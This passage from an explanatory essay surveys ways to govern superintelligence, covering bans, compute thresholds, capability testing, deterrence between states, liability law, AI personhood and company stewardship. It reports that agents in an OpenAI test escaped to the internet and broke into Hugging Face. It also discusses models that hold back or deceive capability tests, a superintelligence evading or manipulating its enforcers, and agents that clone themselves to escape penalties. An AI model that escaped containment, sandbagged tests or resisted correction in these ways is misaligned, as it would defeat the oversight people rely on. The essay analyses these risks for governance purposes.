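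Support for a ban has grown beyond specialists. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The institute pointed to the range of signatories, from Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon to Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, put the number of signatures above 133,000. The Statement does not specify how a prohibition would work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, saw its value in letting people know how many others share their view. In a conference version of their treaty, Scher and colleagues offer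 the treaty as one form the prohibition could take.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to permanently ban artificial superintelligence in the United States, with prison terms of up to 20 years. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass Congress. The bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that models already on sale meet this definition.

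### Counting operations

Lawmakers can avoid arguing about ability by regulating compute, the number of operations used to train a model. Developers can calculate it before training starts, using a common rule of thumb: six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments needs about 9 × 10^24 operations. Large amounts of compute are hard to hide because they are expensive and require specialised chips. Compute is also a rough guide to ability, because models built by the same methods tend to improve predictably as developers use more of it.

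| Rule | Line, in operations | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty, lower line | 10^22 | Training needs approval and monitoring |
| MIRI's draft treaty, upper line | 10^24 | Nobody may train the model |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Developers must disclose safety information |

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or foreseeing that it will, as AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date* explains. The developer must then test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine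 companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026, the Commission has not yet requested technical standards for these models. Companies can follow a code of practice, but doing so does not create a legal presumption that they comply.

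California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Developers above its threshold must publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law relies on disclosure and does not require state approval before a model is released.

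Any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^25 operations to train today would need about 3.3 × 10^24 next year and 1.1 × 10^24 the year after. It would be just as capable and dangerous, but its developer would no longer have to notify the Commission. To keep covering models of that ability, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold by the same proportion every year. After six years it would be about 1.4 × 10^22, close to the point where MIRI's monitoring begins.

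The same trend explains why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips. If an H100 performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about four years to perform 10^24. After two more years of threefold annual gains, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about five months. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

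Developers are using more compute to train models, so more models cross the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the EU threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would soon pass it. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold should rise if its purpose is to single out the leading models, and fall if its purpose is to catch a particular dangerous ability. The Act partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission also designate a model below the threshold on the basis of its abilities, but that again raises the question of how to measure them.

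### Testing for dangerous abilities

AI companies use capability thresholds, which tie safeguards to what a model can do. A company names a dangerous ability in advance, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and decides which protections a model with that ability would need. It then tests each new model, sometimes with extra tools or training that might bring out hidden skills. If a model crosses the threshold before the protections are ready, the company is supposed to withhold it or stop developing more capable ones.

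More efficient training does not weaken these thresholds, because the tests measure what a model can do, however efficiently it was trained. But a system can be tested only once it exists. Failure to find an ability is also weak evidence that the model lacks it, since a better test might have found it or the model might have recognised the test and held back. Testing can also be dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face in July began inside one of OpenAI's own tests, and the company took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had reached the internet, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026).

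According to the same announcement, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their safeguards fell behind, but none has taken meaningful steps to back this up. That is too harsh on at least one point. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against biological and other weapons because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold. Still, adding protections hurts a company much less than stopping, which would let its competitors overtake it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief called for the industry to slow down. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver so that rival companies could coordinate on safety.

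### Deterrence between states

Governments that cannot agree on a halt might still deter one another from racing. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang named this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

A state close to building a superintelligence may come to dominate its rivals if it keeps control of the system, and may endanger them all if it loses control. The rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project. They could start by covertly sabotaging training runs and go as far as physically attacking data centres. A state that expects this has less to gain from racing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought in 2025 that the world was already approaching this situation. To keep it stable, they wanted states to make clear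 how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough of what happens inside the centres.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on timing. A state retaliates after an unmistakable nuclear strike, but it would have to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeded, based on an estimate of its progress. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to leave few outward signs, so the estimate could be badly wrong. A government might start a war over an ordinary data centre, or wait and act too late. Even a successful attack may only delay the project, because the engineers retain their knowledge and can keep copies of the model elsewhere. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2025 research agenda compares four possible responses to advanced AI and concludes that only an off switch, probably followed by a long halt, avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

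The United States and China have taken steps that would help prevent misunderstandings. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). An incident channel could help a government find out whether a failed training run was an accident or an attack, but it does not limit how capable the next model will be.

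### Could people govern something far more capable?

All these measures might fail, or governments might one day lift a halt. Rost asks whether political institutions could then cope, and argues that they rest on an assumption nobody has had to state, that those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal mental ability (cognitive comparability).

Rost tests this on an imaginary case in which a superintelligence holds a limited public office, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. National and local governments keep all their other powers. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve the office and must periodically renew it. Rost assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, so any remaining failures do not depend on hostile machines. Rost judges the arrangement on six dimensions and treats each as a necessary condition.

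| Dimension | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Non-domination | Citizens can contest and check the office's power | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Power stays at the lowest level that can do the job | Structural failure that better design might fix |
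| Institutional resilience | Other institutions keep working if this one fails | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Accountability | The office explains itself and faces sanctions | Failure that depends on current technology |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the system or shut it down | Failure that depends on current technology, though this is disputable |

In discussing legitimacy, Rost distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, although its developer kept the workings secret. The program was opaque, a problem that disclosure could fix. A superintelligence might be incomprehensible, reasoning in ways no human could follow even with full access. Forcing it to reason only in ways people understand would remove the advantage that justified giving it the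 office.

Non-domination means freedom from anyone's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not they use it. Even a perfectly kind superintelligence could therefore dominate people. Citizens normally respond to domination by replacing officials or narrowing their powers, but neither helps when the domination comes from a gap in ability.

The two design problems are more familiar. The first is that a very successful office would tend to grow, because legislatures would give it more work, it could use crises to justify exceeding its mandate, and the boundaries between policy areas are vague. Rost suggests constitutional limits that are hard to change, crisis rules agreed beforehand, and an independent body to settle boundary disputes. The second is that relying on one system creates a single point of failure, which several systems that check one another might avoid.

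Accountability and corrigibility depend on technical progress. Tools that reveal how a model reaches its decisions would make the model easier to hold to account. Corrigibility is harder, because a corrigible superintelligence accepts limits that it could overcome. Either its goals must lead it to accept them, which requires solving the alignment problem, or engineers must build limits that no amount of intelligence can get around, which nobody has yet shown how to do.

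Rost's most useful finding is that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination fail together once people can no longer judge a system's work independently. With a central bank, one of these protections can still work when another fails. The bank may explain its reasoning poorly, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint someone else. With a superintelligence, every protection would depend on people's ability to judge its work. Citizens would need to understand its reasons, overseers would need to evaluate its performance, and anyone who wanted to contest a decision would need to see what was wrong with it.

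If three checks each miss one serious abuse in ten and fail independently, all three will miss the same abuse only once in a thousand cases. That rate can rise to as much as one in ten if they all rely on the same faulty understanding.

Rost's study is a conceptual analysis, so its results depend on its definitions. The six dimensions come largely from democratic theory, which already expects citizens to understand and contest decisions, so a being defined as beyond human understanding seems bound to fail. Rost replies that the framework gives varied results for existing institutions. For example, central banks largely meet the standard for accountability, while emergency powers strain corrigibility. This shows that the framework can distinguish between human institutions, but not that a superintelligence could pass.

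A better objection is that people often judge work they cannot follow by its results, as patients judge a treatment. Rost accepts this for moderate gaps in ability. With a very large gap, the system could influence the measures people use to judge it, and might be the only one able to tell whether those measures still reflected what people cared about. The worry is serious for an office that manages an economy but much less so for one that predicts earthquakes. Rost therefore suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can assess the outcomes. Basing its authority on a fiduciary duty to citizens would not avoid the problem, because citizens would still have to judge the system's performance and be able to remove it.

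Rost's case also differs from the one that worries most regulators, in which people govern a superintelligence that holds no office. In that situation, questions about its right to rule largely disappear, but questions of accountability and corrigibility remain, as does the danger that checks fail together. For example, a company's safety board, a regulator and a court might all rely on the same capability tests. A model that had learned to deceive those tests would get past all three.

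### Who would control the controllers?

Institutions that act early have to watch people who have not yet done any harm, and critics object that this concentrates too much power. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, governments would track chips and researchers, approve training runs and forbid some kinds of research. A council would run the system, initially with only the United States and China as members.

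Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse these powers, but think not halting would be worse. They argue that a private company would then probably build the first superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict the publication of nuclear research. To reduce the risk of abuse, they suggest shared control between countries, narrow legal powers and transparency.

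Scher and colleagues' comparison assumes a superintelligence that obeys its owners. They do not think developers are on course to build an obedient one, so in their view the main danger of continuing is extinction rather than tyranny. Their reply is therefore more likely to persuade someone who expects alignment to succeed but distrusts the companies. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming at all would see the surveillance but not the danger it is meant to prevent, and might prefer to put the effort into resilience.

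The treaty also has no fixed end date. A Roman dictator could serve for at most six months, and Rost notes that Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. Modern emergency powers have tended to outlast their emergencies. MIRI's halt would continue until, for example, alignment researchers had years of success, and the governments holding the powers would decide whether this had happened. Requiring them to renew the treaty every few years would make it harder to keep those powers by default, but it would also give each country a regular chance to leave and start building.

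## What changes if the first question is who answers for the outcome?

The treaties, thresholds and tests described so far are all based on what a machine can do. Under the responsibility framing, the first question is which of the people who build, sell and switch on a system will answer for any harm it does.

People who first ask who answers for the outcome can still think the machines are powerful. Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, told UnHerd that people could use the new technology to destroy themselves. He objects to colleagues describing it as an alien intelligence because he thinks that description leaves people with fewer ways to deal with it.

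### A tool or a creature

In a *New Yorker* essay excerpted in Longreads' *There Is No A.I* (2023), Lanier argues that the most pragmatic position is to think of AI as "a tool, not a creature". He sees large AI models as mash-ups of what people have written, drawn and recorded, which makes using one a way of collaborating with those people. He wants developers to trace valuable outputs back to the people whose work mattered most and pay them, an idea he calls data dignity. In USC Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, he adds that developers who see AI this way can remove the influence of malicious or incompetent sources, while those who see it as a creature can only try to persuade it not to hurt them.

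Lanier's favourite comparison is the Boeing 737 Max. Flight-control software played a part in two crashes that killed hundreds of people, but he blames Boeing for how it sold the aircraft and trained pilots, and for withholding information about the software. When UnHerd's interviewer suggested that his view was merely comforting, he replied that the "mystical version" is the comfortable one, because it frees people from responsibility.

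Lanier concedes that the two descriptions are technically equivalent, so his case depends on whether his description leads to better decisions. It probably does for copyright, pay and product design, but it helps less with prediction. OpenAI could in principle have traced its agents' hacking skills to manuals and forum posts written by people, but it would not have learned from this that the agents were about to break into Hugging Face.

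The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has a firmer argument, which does not depend on what goes into a model. In *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), she points out that "artificial" means that people made the thing, and people are by default responsible for what they make. This is still true of machine learning, because somebody chose the learning method and the data, and decided how to test the system and when it was good enough to release. Developers can easily record all these choices, so Bryson would let courts treat missing records as negligence. Even if nobody can follow a model's inner workings, she argues, auditors can look for evidence that people followed proper procedures, just as they audit companies without examining employees' synapses.

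Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article for the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, Georgia Tech internet governance scholar Milton Mueller calls AGI an illusion that distorts the governance of digital technology and distracts from it. Even if he is wrong and AGI is possible, a company that built it could not use it as an excuse, because the company would have chosen to do so.

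### What "responsible" means

People who argue about responsibility for AI often mean different things by the word. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias imagined an improved version of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, that learns that galloping saves its battery. It gallops into a small child and injures him.

Causal responsibility covers everything that contributed to the injury, including the robot, Sony's engineers and the parents who switched it on. Moral responsibility is narrower, because it makes blame appropriate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts require that a person had some control over the outcome, could have known what might follow, and was free to act otherwise. The parents probably couldn't have known that the robot might injure their child. Legal responsibility falls on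 anyone a court can punish or order to pay, and the law may make Sony pay for the child's treatment without finding that anyone at Sony deserved blame.

Accountability is a duty to answer for an outcome by explaining what happened, putting it right and showing what will change. Writing about computers in the 1990s, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum distinguished it from liability. Once a court has found someone to pay, liability no longer concerns anyone else, whereas a whole team can be accountable at once, from the day it starts work.

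### The responsibility gap

Matthias used the robot and several similar machines to argue that traditional ways of assigning responsibility were about to fail. He started from the principle that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not control.

The operating manual for an ordinary machine divides control between the user and the manufacturer. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle normally is to blame, because they knew what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame, because candles are not supposed to explode.

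A machine that continues to learn while in use has no fixed set of behaviours. Matthias describes 16 lifts in a 90-storey tower, run by software that keeps adjusting to the traffic. If a week-long conference opens on the 34th floor, the software must discover by trial and error that idle lifts should wait there, and then unlearn this when the conference ends. This process involves mistakes. One day the system strands an executive for half an hour, who misses an important meeting as a result. The manufacturer could not have predicted that particular failure, and the building's owner only switched the system on.

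Putting a person in charge of every decision would close the responsibility gap, which consists of harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Matthias thinks this is often impossible. The lifts involve too many variables for anyone to supervise in real time. He also describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Requiring a pathologist to check each result would make the program pointless. He also thinks society will not give up such machines, so some of these harms will remain.

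The most effective reply looks for responsibility in earlier choices. A driver may be too drunk to control the car at the moment of a crash, but they chose to drink. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turn this idea into a design requirement called tracing. It says that a company should set up its system so that at least one person understands it well enough, and is aware enough of the moral stakes, to answer for what it does. Their second requirement, tracking, is that the system must respond to the reasons its users care about. A program meant to warn farmers about wolves fails this requirement if it has learned to recognise snow instead.

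Matthias anticipated part of this reply. He allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be at fault for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning, but he calls this "a different point", when it is arguably the main one. Nobody can foresee which patient the cancer program will misdiagnose, but its developers can measure how often it will be wrong, and somebody decides that this rate is acceptable. Matthias objects that a statistic is no guarantee against error, but courts do not usually require such a guarantee, and as Bryson notes, they already handle medical risks as probabilities.

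The remaining gap is smaller and covers kinds of harm that no reasonable test would have revealed. As Matthias himself says, society already deals with accidents that are nobody's fault by spreading the cost through taxes and insurance. Victims can therefore receive compensation even when no one is to blame.

### Many hands

It can also be hard to blame any one person when many were at fault, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses and contributed to three deaths. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner investigated the accidents and found software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and weak follow-up of earlier accidents. They found it hard to blame any one person because each lapse might have been harmless without the others.

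AI agents add to the number of parties involved in an outcome. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that combine a base model from one company, further training by another and data from a third. If such an agent fails, each supplier can truthfully say that it did not build the agent.

Nissenbaum listed three barriers to accountability besides many hands. Programmers treat bugs as inevitable, staff blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of a product while their licences disclaim responsibility for how it performs. Her answer to many hands was to make everyone connected with the outcome answerable instead of looking for a single culprit. For compensation, the law has joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any party at fault and leaves the parties to divide the bill among themselves.

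Without such rules, blame tends to fall on the person closest to the accident. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

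An analyst who works from this framing will therefore worry about companies that release systems after hurried tests, supply chains in which nobody keeps records, and executives who blame the model. Even a crude credit-scoring program can raise all three concerns. The analyst will worry less about dangers for which it is hard to hold anyone responsible. These include a machine that escapes despite its developers' care, a race between governments that is largely beyond the reach of courts, and harm to people not yet born, who cannot sue.

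### Liability, insurance and signatures

Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. This is difficult when the evidence is inside an AI laboratory and no settled standard of care exists. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its system causes, however careful it was. The company then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including research that courts would not have known to require.

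One objection to strict liability is that it punishes people who did nothing wrong. Its defenders answer that paying compensation isn't a punishment, and that a company can pass the expected cost on to customers, who benefit from the product. A more practical objection is that high payouts could keep useful products off the market, such as a diagnostic program that makes fewer mistakes than the available doctors.

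A right to compensation is worth little if the defendant has no money. Lawmakers can make insurance compulsory, as most countries do for drivers. Insurers have their own money at stake, so they may inspect companies and charge careless ones more. Car insurers can price risk well because they have records of millions of accidents. An insurer pricing a catastrophe that has never happened would have to rely on much the same uncertain tests as a regulator.

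A third measure, traceable human sign-off, requires a named person to approve a system before it runs, with a record of what that person knew. Bryson (2018), in *How do we hold AI itself accountable?*, argues that whoever chooses to let a system operate autonomously should pay the fine or go to jail if it breaks the law. Secure logs of the system's training, inputs and decisions would supply the evidence, as account books do in a fraud case.

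Sign-off protects people only if the person signing can judge the decision and refuse it. One operator of the Therac-25 had seen so many cryptic error messages that she ignored them. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Two nearby warships had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but their captains did not object because they assumed that the *Vincennes*, with its advanced system for tracking aircraft, had better information. Sign-off is therefore likely to work better for the release of a model, which a manager can consider for several weeks with the test results at hand, than for each of the thousands of actions an agent takes in a day.

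### A firm that cannot pay

An arithmetical problem remains even if courts work perfectly. Suppose an AI company has assets of $10 billion, and its system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1,000 billion. The company could reduce that chance to 1 in 10,000 by spending $500 million a year.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
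| Society's expected loss | $1 billion | $100 million | $900 million |
| The firm's expected loss | $10 million | $1 million | $9 million |

The precaution costs $500 million and gains society $900 million a year, so it is well worth taking. But the firm can lose no more than it owns, so the same $500 million would save it only $9 million. A profit-seeking board would refuse, and strict liability would not change that decision, because the figures in the table are already based on the firm paying for any disaster with everything it owns.

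Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. The $500 million precaution would pay for itself only if the firm stood to lose about $556 billion ($500 million divided by the 0.0009 reduction in risk). Requiring the firm to hold $50 billion in capital would raise its expected saving to only $45 million.

Full insurance would solve the problem only if an insurer could pay $1,000 billion and could tell that the precaution had reduced the risk. A fair premium for that much cover would be $1 billion a year without the precaution and $100 million with it, so the firm would take the precaution and come out $400 million ahead. If its product could not earn enough to cover both the precaution and the smaller premium, the firm should arguably not be in business.

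The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Carelessness that could lead to a catastrophe will often cause smaller accidents first. When one of these reaches court, Weil would have the firm pay for the damage, plus punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, but Weil would remove that requirement.

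In the example, the firm could not pay for $990 billion of the possible harm, which amounts to an expected loss of $990 million a year. If the same weakness causes a smaller accident about once in ten years, charging the firm $9.9 billion for each one would make it bear that loss in advance. If the precaution makes small accidents ten times rarer as well, the expected charge falls to $99 million a year, which gives the firm a good reason to spend the $500 million.

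The firm can only just pay $9.9 billion, however. If warning accidents came once in a hundred years, the right charge would be $99 billion, and the firm would be judgment-proof again. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster nobody has seen. The charge faces a constitutional obstacle in the United States too, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the small accident did $100 million of damage, Weil's $9.9 billion charge would be 99 times the compensation. He also recommends strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would matter more for moderate harms.

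The threat of prison works differently because it does not depend on the firm's finances. But a director's punishment cannot exceed a lifetime in prison, however large the harm, and criminal courts require much stronger proof than civil ones.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union has gone furthest in adapting strict liability to AI. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is due to cover products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise after sale through updates or learning, as long as it still controls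 the product.

This answers much of Matthias's argument, since the maker of the galloping robot could no longer escape liability by saying that the robot had taught itself. But the directive leaves the smaller version of the gap open, because it keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Countries can remove that defence for some kinds of product. The directive covers injury, psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses, and it does not require manufacturers to have insurance.

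The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence and allowed courts to presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI did. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A job applicant unfairly rejected by an AI system must still rely mainly on national law and separate rules against discrimination.

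In the United States, most claims fall under state law. A California statute in force since January 2026 removes one of Nissenbaum's barriers by barring companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In November the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. A Canadian tribunal had already heard a similar argument in 2024, when Air Canada suggested that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had misinformed a grieving passenger about refunds, and the tribunal made the airline pay.

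### Should an AI be a legal person?

Air Canada's argument failed because no law had made the chatbot a person, but a legislature could pass such a law. Companies are legal persons, so they can own property, sign contracts and appear in court, and New Zealand has given the same status to a river. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused, but the Commission dismissed the idea.

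Bryson thinks it was right to. The law keeps order mainly by deterring wrongdoing, and its penalties work because humans dread isolation, poverty and loss of standing. She imagines a robot fitted with a bomb that explodes if it is left alone for five minutes. Being alone would harm the robot far more than it would harm a human, but no other part of the robot would care. If punishment cannot deter an AI, an AI with legal personhood would work as a shell company. A firm could automate part of its business, assign the liability to the machine and limit its losses to the cost of setting the machine up.

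Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of law. Most states could make an AI a legal person and none has to, but Chesterman thinks all should refrain for now. Courts can trace a company's decisions to human beings, but an electronic person would let people avoid responsibility. Commerce doesn't require the change either, since the law already treats a contract made by software as the act of whoever uses the software. Chesterman would rather make code traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and require money to be set aside for possible harm. He doesn't rule out personhood for a machine that proves to be conscious, since consciousness would be a reason to protect it. The US states of Idaho and Utah have already passed laws against AI personhood.

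Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind think this leaves out an important case, in which an AI agent earns enough to pay for its own servers, its owner dies, and years later the agent does serious harm, leaving nobody to sue. Maritime law had a similar problem with ships whose owners were far away or hidden behind other companies, so it let courts arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the victims, even though no one thought the ship was conscious. Leibo and colleagues regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so it might let people sue an AI without giving it a vote. They would require such an agent to be registered and to have capital or insurance, and they compare this to the *peculium*, a fund that Roman masters let slaves trade with.

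Ships are an imperfect comparison because a ship is valuable and cannot copy itself, whereas Leibo and colleagues admit that an agent facing a penalty might clone itself and obtain new credentials. The *peculium* also capped the master's liability at the value of the fund, which for a dangerous AI would recreate the judgment-proof firm. Most of the protection in Leibo and colleagues' scheme comes from the money and the register. A government could require both from whoever launches an agent, and require hosting companies to shut it down if its owner disappears, without calling the agent a person.

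Their case is strongest where that approach fails, for example when an anonymous group runs an agent on a freely available model and on computers in several countries. Seizing the agent's funds would compensate some victims, and disabling it would prevent further harm. But Bryson's objection still applies, because neither measure would deter anyone.

### When nobody is left to sue

A court can hold a firm liable only if the court survives the disaster. If the possible disaster in the worked example were human extinction, the firm's expected legal bill would be zero, however strict the statute. Its owners would still have some reason for care because they would die too, but each would be weighing only their own life against the chance of a fortune. Weil's charge for smaller accidents helps only if smaller accidents come first, and Bensinger and other supporters of a halt expect little warning.

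Naming a responsible person also does not give that person control. Bryson insists that the human who answers for a system must be the one who controls it. That rule is sensible for chatbots and cars, but an executive who had accepted responsibility for a superintelligence and could not stop it would be there to take the blame, as Uber's safety driver was. Chesterman acknowledges that licensing, liability and sanctions depend on the state's power to compel obedience, and that a superintelligence might evade them or manipulate the people who enforce them.

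Someone who holds the responsibility framing can answer that people are in control when they decide to build the system, and that the law can act then. Police can arrest a drunk driver before he hits anyone. A legislature could likewise make it a crime to train or release a powerful system without first showing that its operators can shut it down, and the prison terms in the Sanders and Casar bill follow the same logic. This is a good answer to the objection about timing, but a prosecutor would need a way to tell which systems are powerful enough to count and whether a shutdown would really work, and developers still find both difficult to measure. The law could also be enforced only against people whom some court can have arrested, which excludes a government running its own secret project.

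## Who should be steward of the long-term future, and can an AI be one?

Under the stewardship framing, somebody has a duty towards the whole future, including people not yet born, like a guardian's duty to an orphan. Guardians look after the child's health, schooling and money together for years, and they can't excuse a bad result by showing that they never hurt the child themselves. The child may also be too young to complain. This duty is much wider than that of a court, which doesn't follow how a victim gets on after it has made someone pay for the harm.

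The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the idea its best-known form in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that older ethics dealt mostly with neighbours and visible effects, but modern technology lets one generation ruin the conditions of life for all later ones. His rule was to act only in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". His models of responsibility were the parent and the statesman. A parent's duty covers every part of the child's life, never pauses, and includes preparing the child to do without the parent, whereas a doctor's duty covers one illness and ends with the treatment.

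Jonas also argued that when forecasts conflict and humanity's existence is at stake, people should give more weight to the bad forecast, because nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's future. This rule works well if one option is clearly safe, but it gives less guidance if building a powerful AI might cause a catastrophe and not building it might leave people helpless against a different one.

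Jonas explains why people should care for the future, but a duty to care does not determine who may give orders. The legal philosopher Evan Fox-Decent derives a state's authority from its position as a fiduciary, someone who holds power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. As Rost explains, such authority rests on obligation rather than consent or superior knowledge. Beneficiaries need not have chosen their fiduciary, so they can include people who do not exist yet. But the arrangement must also remain revocable. Unborn people cannot revoke it, so someone alive has to do it for them, and that person's interests may differ from theirs.

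### A trust above a company

Anthropic has an unusually elaborate form of company stewardship. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against those of people the company affects and against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The company described its structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October 2026, before a planned sale of shares to the public.

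The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share in Anthropic, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The share pays no dividends, and the trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the trust has four trustees and one empty seat. The chair runs a global health charity, and the others are the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they work mainly by choosing directors and giving advice.

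Most other votes belong to the seven co-founders. Their joint company will hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow those of the public stockholders. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the founders own about 10% of the company. Each has promised to give away 80% of their own stake, which would leave the founders with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the vote. The Class F share lapses after the joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which slow a hostile takeover, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains.

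The case for this structure is that investors cannot force the company to choose profit over safety. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis contrasts this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to stockholders by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation are allowed to weigh that concern. But they have wide freedom to decide what benefits the public, and another expert, Sarah Kreps, expects the real test to come when the public benefit is expensive.

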